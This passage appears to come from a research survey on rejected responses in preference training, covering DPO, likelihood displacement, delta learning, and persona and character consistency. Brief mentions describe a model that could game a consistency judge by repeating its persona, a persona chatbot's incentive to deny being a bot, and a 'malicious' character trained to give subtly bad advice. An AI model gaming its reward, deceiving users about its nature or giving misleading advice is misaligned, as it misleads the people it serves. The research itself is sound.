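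In Tajwar and colleagues' tests of DPO, the origin of the pairs may also have affected likelihood displacement. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on AlpacaFarm pairs became less likely to give either the chosen or the rejected responses, while a seven-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback became more likely to give the chosen ones. They suggest that UltraFeedback's pairs differ more in meaning because they often come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The difference in model size may also have contributed. Pairs sampled from a single model target its real mistakes, but if their explanation is right, the two responses may be too alike.

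*CroCo* (2026) makes a more direct comparison on multilingual models. The researchers trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses, then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B. Training on EuroLLM-9B's own responses beat the alternatives in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's responses, the gains over the starting model were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the responses, not their quality. But aya-3B is also a smaller model, and its responses replaced both the chosen and the rejected ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of off-policy rejected responses.

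### Near misses and obvious mistakes

A rejected response can be plausible or plainly absurd. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared these possibilities on ARC, a collection of school science questions with several answers to choose from. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B, one on correct answers and one on wrong ones, both by ordinary likelihood training. To answer a new question, they scored each option by

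$$\log p_{\text{correct}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{wrong}}(y \mid x)$$

and picked the highest. An option scores well if the first version finds it much more probable than the second does.

The original model answered 60.0% of the test questions correctly, and the version trained only on correct answers reached 66.3%. The combined system reached 81.2% when the wrong answers were other options for the same question, such as "salt water" for a question about which substance is a compound. It reached about 70% when the wrong answers were unrelated sentences from another test. Accuracy rose by nearly 15 points when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128, whereas doubling the number of correct answers usually added less than one point.

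This is good evidence that near misses help a system recognise wrong answers, even when they are not sampled from the model. However, the wrong options in training and testing came from the same question collection, so the second version may also have learned how that collection's authors phrase wrong answers. The method also avoids the main risk in DPO, because training never pushes an answer's probability down. Instead, the second version learns to produce wrong answers, and the scoring step subtracts its scores. Hamdan and Yuret did not test DPO, and they note that their system cannot easily write text.

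The result therefore conflicts less than it might seem to with Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs cause displacement. A near miss can be an excellent example for training a classifier but a risky rejected response for DPO. Sai and colleagues, too, used their difficult replies to train evaluation metrics rather than chatbots.

### Pairs from models weaker than the one in training

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference in quality between two responses can matter more than the quality of either. A model can then learn from a pair even if it could have written a better response than the chosen one.

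Their simplest experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Likelihood training on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three headings chosen over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, DPO hardly changed the average, which was 6.1. The model trained on three headings over two had learned the direction of the difference, toward more headings, and went far past the number in either response.

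A larger experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For the original Tülu 3 preference data, strong models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them. DPO on that data raised the average to 63.0. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B with responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and always marked the larger model's response as chosen, without judging any pair individually. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. In 80.5% of cases, GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's response was better.

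Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference in ratings grew to about 0.55, but larger differences brought little further gain. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse than before training. The probability of both the preferred and rejected responses fell in these cases. Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good behaviour because the rejected responses were much better than what Tülu could write.

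*Olmo 3* (2025) applied this idea to train the open model of the same name. Further likelihood training on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but the same responses became useful when paired with worse ones for DPO. The rejected responses were deliberately made as poor as possible, almost the opposite of looking for near misses. Later evidence is less favourable to a fixed recipe. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs made with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B underperformed on an OLMo 2 preference dataset, where average changes in benchmark scores included a gain of 1.6% and a loss of 3.0%.

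The delta learning results and the on-policy studies suggest different answers about how much the origin of a pair matters. Tülu gained six points from responses it had not written, so a large improvement doesn't require on-policy data. But Geng and colleagues compared those pairs with other preference data, not with a matched set in which both responses came from Tülu, so on-policy pairs might have done better. In *CroCo*, the model's own responses worked better than another model's, but that study used different languages and models. The findings are compatible if off-policy pairs work when the difference between the two responses is useful and on-policy pairs often work better.

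### Hand-written contradictions as rejected responses

No published experiment appears to have directly compared hand-written contradictions with sampled ones in DPO. Such a test would use the same contexts and chosen replies in both conditions, with rejected replies written by people in one and sampled from the model in the other. People would then need to judge the trained chatbots' replies, since a detector could favour the chatbot trained on contradictions from the same source as its own training data.

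Existing evidence suggests that hand-written contradictions should not be the only rejected responses. Chatbots make mistakes that DECODE's writers did not, including replies that contradict themselves. The model may also already assign the hand-written lines low probability, and DPO would still lower it because its weight depends on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

If a hand-written contradiction were paired with a reply sampled from the model, the two would differ in style, length and vocabulary as well as consistency. DPO can strongly amplify a small, regular difference, as the experiment with bold headings shows, so the model might learn to sound less like a crowdworker without becoming more consistent. Taking both replies from people would reduce this risk. In DECODE, the line that originally followed the context could sometimes serve as the chosen reply, although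 a deliberate contradiction may still sound different from ordinary conversation.

Hand-written examples remain useful for serious faults that rarely appear in samples. Developers could follow He and Glass by training only on examples that the model considers likely in some context. For common contradictions, sampling replies from the model and labeling them seems more promising, but automatic labels are not yet reliable enough to use unchecked. Suppose that 30% of replies are contradictory, roughly the rate in Sato and colleagues' collection, and that a detector correctly labels 75% of the contradictory replies and 75% of the consistent ones. Only about 56% of the replies it flags would then be contradictory. People could improve the dataset by checking the flagged replies, and this may be a better use of their time than writing new contradictions.

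## Contradictory and out-of-character responses in persona and character training

Several later projects use reinforcement learning or DPO to keep a chatbot consistent with its persona, the same problem that motivated Dialogue NLI. In the earliest of these, a bad response is one that contradicts a persona sentence. Recent work on the character of assistants broadens the definition, which can include correct and polite answers that lack the intended personality.

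### Dialogue NLI labels as rewards

Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the three-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on replies with a reward of +1 or −1. Meta had already fine-tuned this chatbot on PersonaChat, but Shea and Yu argue that it remained inconsistent because likelihood training never penalizes contradictions.

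To obtain the rewards, they searched Dialogue NLI for pairs made up of an utterance from a PersonaChat conversation and a persona sentence. They added the sentence to the speaker's persona and kept the utterance as the reply. Entailing pairs received a reward of +1 and contradicting pairs received −1. They dropped neutral pairs and removed any other persona sentences that might conflict with the new one. About 42,000 replies remained.

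In one of their examples, the speaker says, "i grew up in a very small town." The reward is −1, apparently because the persona includes "i was born in london." Unlike the contradictions in DECODE, this reply comes from ordinary conversation and is wrong only because of the persona, so a model can't learn to recognise such replies by a deliberately contrary style.

The example also shows a weakness in the labels, since someone born in London could have grown up in a small town. Shea and Yu call their rewards human-annotated, but the rewards come from Dialogue NLI's rules, which produced many doubtful contradiction labels.

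Online reinforcement learning, such as PPO in RLHF, has the model write new replies throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. The reward has to cover both fluency and consistency, or the chatbot may start writing nonsense. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed collection of replies. Shea and Yu's collection was fluent human text, so they could reward consistency alone, but the training never penalizes the chatbot for contradictions in its own replies.

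### How the rewards change the model

Because other people wrote the replies, the method needs importance weights. Each weight is the probability of a token under the chatbot divided by its probability under whatever process produced the reply. The second probability is unknown. An earlier method called GOLD treats it as constant, which leaves the chatbot's own probability $p$ as the weight. Shea and Yu also propose a variant, VaRMI, which uses $p$ for bad replies but sets the weight to 1 for good ones, on the assumption that the chatbot has already learned to imitate them. For a token in a reply with reward $R$, the update is

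$$R\,w\,\nabla \log p, \qquad w_{\text{GOLD}} = p, \qquad w_{\text{VaRMI}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R = +1 \\ p & \text{if } R = -1 \end{cases}$$

With a reward and a weight of 1, this is ordinary likelihood training. VaRMI therefore combines likelihood training on good replies with a penalty on bad ones, as Li and colleagues did. Its penalty pushes down the logit of an unwanted token in proportion to $p(1-p)$, whereas the push is proportional to $p$ under unlikelihood and $1-p$ under likelihood minimization. For a token with a probability of 0.01, VaRMI's push is 0.0099, almost the same as unlikelihood's 0.01. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.09, a tenth of unlikelihood's 0.9. Shea and Yu kept the weights above a small minimum to speed up training, so a slight push remains no matter how improbable the token becomes.

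Shea and Yu cite Li and colleagues and criticise unlikelihood training for treating entailing and neutral replies as equally good, which is true of Li and colleagues' experiment. They also argue that it can make replies incoherent because it punishes individual tokens. This second objection is less convincing, because their own method assigns one reward to a reply but still applies it to every token, including the harmless ones.

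VaRMI also requires rewards that are good or bad in absolute terms, not relative to a baseline. Contradiction labels meet this condition, but preference pairs don't.

### Better consistency, and too much persona

Dialogue NLI includes a ranking test of 542 conversations. For each conversation, the chatbot ranks 31 candidate replies: the true reply, ten that entail it, ten that are neutral and ten that contradict it. The table shows which kind of reply the chatbot ranked first.

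| Training | True reply | Entailing | Neutral | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 26.6% | 29.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 30.4% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| GOLD | 37.5% | 37.3% | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| VaRMI | 37.6% | 37.6% | 4.4% | 20.3% |

Choosing at random would produce a contradiction 32% of the time, so the original chatbot hardly avoided contradictions, although it was good at finding the true reply. Both offline methods cut the contradiction rate by about a third. The online method made no significant difference, but its reward came from a classifier trained on MultiNLI, not from Dialogue NLI labels, so the comparison doesn't show that offline training is inherently better.

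On other held-out replies, GOLD made contradictions less probable, but it also made good replies less probable, by a smaller amount. This looks like likelihood displacement, although GOLD uses no preference pairs. VaRMI made good replies more probable and nearly doubled the loss on contradictions. The difference is probably due to the weights, since GOLD gives almost no weight to an improbable token in a good reply, while VaRMI gives it full weight.

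Shea and Yu then had 90 people each chat with one of three versions of the chatbot, 30 per version, and rate the conversation from 1 to 5. After the chat, they saw the persona and rated how well the chatbot had represented it.

| Version | Conversation quality | Representation of persona |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| GOLD | 2.77 | 4.30 |
| VaRMI | 3.33 | 3.97 |

VaRMI's gain in quality is only about half its standard error, and its gain on the persona rating is about equal to its standard error. Shea and Yu report both gains as significant after correcting for differences between raters. GOLD's improvement on the persona rating is clearer, but its conversations were worse. Several users complained that it ignored what they said and talked about its persona. One GOLD chatbot played a devout Catholic who loved pizza. When a user asked how often it went to confession,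 it replied, "Every time i eat pizza."

The reply contradicts nothing in the persona. The behaviour may come from the training data, because after neutral pairs were dropped, every rewarded reply expressed a persona fact. The participants' rating has a related flaw, since a chatbot can score higher by mentioning its persona more often, even if it contradicts itself just as much. Shea and Yu recognise that the highest persona rating may not be the best.

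### Consistency as a reward for simulated people

Researchers also use language models to play patients, students and other people when training or testing systems that will talk to real people. A model playing a depressed patient may become cheerful after a few turns of therapy. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggest that RLHF contributes to this by teaching models to be helpful and pleasant. A tone that people prefer in an assistant can therefore be out of character for a simulated patient.

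They measured consistency with a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, which returns $J(x,y) = 1$ if line $y$ is consistent with text $x$ and 0 if it is not. For a persona prompt $P$ and the simulated person's lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$, two of their three measures are

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t), \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

The first measure is the share of lines that fit the persona, and the second is the share that don't contradict any earlier line. For the third, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, the simulated person answers them during the conversation, and the judge checks the answers.

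The formula for $C_{\text{line}}$ has the same structure as DECODE's utterance-pair detector, which flags a reply if it conflicts with any one earlier line. However, Abdulhai and colleagues credit the measure to research on logical consistency in ChatGPT, not to DECODE, and cite Nie and colleagues only for the observation that language models are inconsistent. In practice, their judge reads the whole history at once and lists the lines that conflict.

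A model's lines can agree with one another while contradicting its assigned persona. In one conversation, the persona is Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery, but the model playing him claims to come from the Pacific Northwest and work in search and rescue, then builds on that story. With two of the three models in the study, fewer lines fitted the persona as conversations grew longer, while the lines agreed more with one another. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used $C_{\text{prompt}}$, which measures agreement with the persona, as the reward.

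The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for three roles: a partner in open conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient. They first used likelihood training on about 39,000 lines generated by three models, then PPO, with the judge scoring each new line. They also tested KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. The table shows the share of lines that the judge found consistent with the persona.

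| Role | Original model | Likelihood training | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 61.9% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Student | 82.4% | 82.6% | 58.5% | 99.4% |
| Patient | 65.7% | 56.1% | 33.9% | 90.4% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%. The closest figure in the results is 58.5%, the relative increase in consistency for the conversation partner, from 61.9% to 98.1%. The share of inconsistent lines for that role fell by 95%, from 38.1% to 1.9%. By the same calculation, the reduction was 97% for the student and 72% for the patient.

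But for the conversation partner, likelihood training alone had achieved nearly all of this. The evidence for reinforcement learning comes from the other two roles, especially the patient, where likelihood training made the model less consistent than before. KTO did even worse in both roles, despite using negative labels. It also learned from a fixed set of lines while PPO learned from new ones, so it is unclear from the comparison which difference mattered.

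### How far to trust the judge

The same judge supplied the rewards and the final scores. Its ratings of whether a line fitted the persona matched people's ratings in 75% of cases for open conversation, 90% for students and 88% for patients. People agreed with one another 71% to 75% of the time, so the judge was about as reliable as a human rater on this measure. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the gains from PPO, but the sample was only ten dialogues for each role.

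Some of the judge's printed verdicts are doubtful. One persona describes Alex, an IT technician with imposter syndrome who attributes his success to luck. Alex tells the therapist he feels he is living on borrowed time and that one wrong move could bring everything down. The judge marks this as inconsistent because the persona mentions luck but not fear of disaster, though many people would consider such fear typical of imposter syndrome. When Alex later describes himself as just lucky, the judge accepts it. A model could exploit such a judge by repeating its own profile, much as the GOLD chatbot kept returning to pizza.

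GPT-4o mini's ratings suggest that the trained patient's conversational quality may be limited. The patient scored 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness, compared with 72% on both for the trained conversation partner. No scores are given for the original model, so these ratings don't show that training caused the problem. The model's ability to follow general instructions hardly changed. It won 22.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 22.9% before training.

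Rewarding consistency with a fixed persona can also penalise realistic change. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people change their beliefs and how they talk. A simulated patient who gradually improves may be more realistic than one who remains equally depressed for 60 turns, but the reward favours the second.

### Rejected replies made without the right persona

Training a character with DPO instead requires a rejected reply for each prompt, and researchers have found several ways to produce out-of-character ones.

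*Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) collected rejected replies with a prompt that included the conversation but marked the user's persona and the character as unknown. Such a reply might contradict the character by accident, but it might equally be a sensible line that the character could have said. *PsyAgent* (2026) takes its chosen responses from the earlier fine-tuning data, which was written to suit a personality profile. A program then degrades each chosen response, using one of several recipes, to produce the rejected one.

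In both cases, the researchers label a response as rejected based on how they made it, so nobody has to judge every pair. But the rejected response can differ from the chosen one in ways that have little to do with consistency. If it comes from a model that knows nothing about the character, it will probably mention the character less often. DPO can strongly amplify a regular difference like this, as the experiment with bold headings showed, and might produce another chatbot that constantly talks about itself.

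Giving the model a wrong persona instead of none should reduce this risk, because both replies would then mention a character, but only one would mention the right character. Shea and Yu did something similar when they kept a human reply and changed the persona paired with it.

*Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (2024) comes closer to using contradictions, but treats role-play itself as the fault. The system prompt describes an honest, neutral assistant, and the user then tells it, "You are Bill Gates." After the model answers, a second prompt has it identify how the answer contradicts the description of the assistant, and a third has it rewrite the answer. Scores run from 0 for a role-played answer to 5 for one in the assistant's voice. A reply in Gates's voice would be a good example in most role-play data, but it is a bad one here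 because the model is supposed to keep the assistant persona.

This conflict also arises in persona training. Shea and Yu point out that a chatbot with a human persona has an incentive to deny being a bot, since admitting it would contradict the persona. They told all their participants that the conversation was with a chatbot.

### Character training for assistants

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used DPO to change an assistant's usual personality. AI companies do this too but have published few details, and Maiya and colleagues describe theirs as the first open implementation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones.

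Each character has a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous assistant includes a willingness to tease people gently. For each preference pair, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a question with the constitution in its prompt, and the model being trained answers the same question without it. The larger model's answer is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response.

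The rejected response is thus the model's ordinary answer, and its only fault may be that it lacks the character. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama replies, "I can't help with that." After training, the sarcastic and poetic versions still refuse, the first with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the second with talk of rivers carving stone. For the malicious character, the chosen answer often contains subtly bad advice, while the rejected one may be honest and useful.

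The two answers also come from different models, so they reflect general differences between GLM's writing and the smaller model's. Having GLM write both answers, one with the constitution and one without it, would have removed these differences. A general drift towards GLM's style could not by itself produce 11 recognisable characters, but it could affect other results.

Maiya and colleagues added safeguards to DPO in the form of a per-token KL penalty and a likelihood term on the chosen response with a weight of 0.1. They cite *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* for the likelihood term, along with the reasoning paper by Pang and colleagues that Meta had cited for the same purpose.

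In a second stage, the model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as diary entries and biographies, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then learns from these texts by likelihood training, without rejected responses.

### What the character training achieved

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the character lasted by training a classifier to identify which of the 11 characters had produced a response. In one test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." The earlier answer made it easy for the trained model to return to the ordinary voice. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it identified the character, where 1 is perfect.

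| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The classifier could often recognise the characters after the DPO stage, and the second stage made them much more stable. When users told the models to stop role-playing, the fully trained models stayed in character more reliably on average than models that were only prompted with the constitution.

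GLM 4.5 Air judged responses from full training more coherent than those from the DPO stage alone in 75% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Full training beat prompting in 89% of comparisons with Llama and 93% with Qwen, but only 57% with Gemma. GLM had also written the chosen responses, so its judgments may have been biased towards its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based evaluation can be circular and recommend adding human raters.

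Another experiment measured which traits the models tended to show. The researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and GLM guessed its choice from the response. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated an Elo rating for each of about 150 traits. Training for the loving character made the three models much more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The traits that fell were those a reader of the constitution would expect, such as arrogance, which it opposes. Elo ratings are relative, so some traits had to fall when others rose, and which traits fell is more informative than the fact that some did.

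The paper's claim that character training does not reduce general ability is too strong. The researchers ran five benchmarks on three of the characters and reported notable losses only for the malicious one, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% for the character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% for the loving one. With standard errors of 1.2 points, these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Most other changes for these two characters were smaller, and Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose by more than ten points.

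The experiments also leave the value of the rejected responses unclear. Maiya and colleagues compare the DPO stage with the full procedure, but not with likelihood training on the chosen responses alone. That comparison would show how much the model gains from using its ordinary answers as rejected responses.

### Contradicting a fact or departing from a manner

Shea and Yu's bad replies contradict a stated fact, at least according to the rules. The simulated patients and students can get their biography wrong or behave unlike the person described. In *Open Character Training*, the rejected response usually departs from the character's manner or values and need not contradict anything the assistant has said about itself.

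Readers can spot a factual contradiction in a single reply, but they may need to see many replies to notice that an assistant lacks its intended manner. Even a humorous assistant can give a plain answer now and then, so the problem appears only when nearly every answer is plain. Like the overused replies that He and Glass targeted, plain answers only need to become less common. Values fall between facts and manner, since one piece of flattery can violate a commitment to candour. But Maiya and colleagues did not select rejected answers for violating a value.

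Evaluators can grade these faults by severity. In the five-point scoring guide in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), a reply with slightly generic wording can still earn a 4, while the description of a 2 includes direct conflicts with the character's profile. DPO has no such scale, so it gives two pairs with the same margin the same weight, even if one rejected response is bland and the other is a flat contradiction.

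A single overall preference can also hide the difference. For its evaluation, *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2025) prompts a judge to choose the better of two replies by considering conversational ability, consistency, attractiveness and overall quality together, so a lively reply could win despite contradicting the character. In the human evaluation for *CRPO* (2026), however, a system had to be better on both knowledge and style to win a comparison.

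Even the factual cases are not always clear. In an example from *CRPO*, a character who struggles to support herself has said that she never has holidays. A user suggests that her schedule is flexible. In one system's reply, she agrees that her business is flexible but adds that she works a lot. The paper presents the question as a trap with a false premise, yet a person can have flexible hours and no holidays. The reference reply also suggests that she has some freedom, though it "comes at a price."

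The further the bad responses are from factual contradictions, the weaker the links to earlier dialogue research. Shea and Yu reuse Dialogue NLI and PersonaChat, cite both unlikelihood papers and built their system in ParlAI. Abdulhai and colleagues cite Shea and Yu as well as DECODE, and model their open conversations on PersonaChat. Natasha Jaques, one of Abdulhai's co-authors, also co-wrote the 2020 chatbot paper that Rafailov and colleagues credit for the KL-penalized objective. Maiya and colleagues cite PersonaChat and a 2016 paper on persona-based conversation models, but only to support the claim that a system's character affects how people experience it. They do not cite Dialogue NLI, DECODE or the unlikelihood papers, and their method of making rejected responses does not require defining a contradiction.
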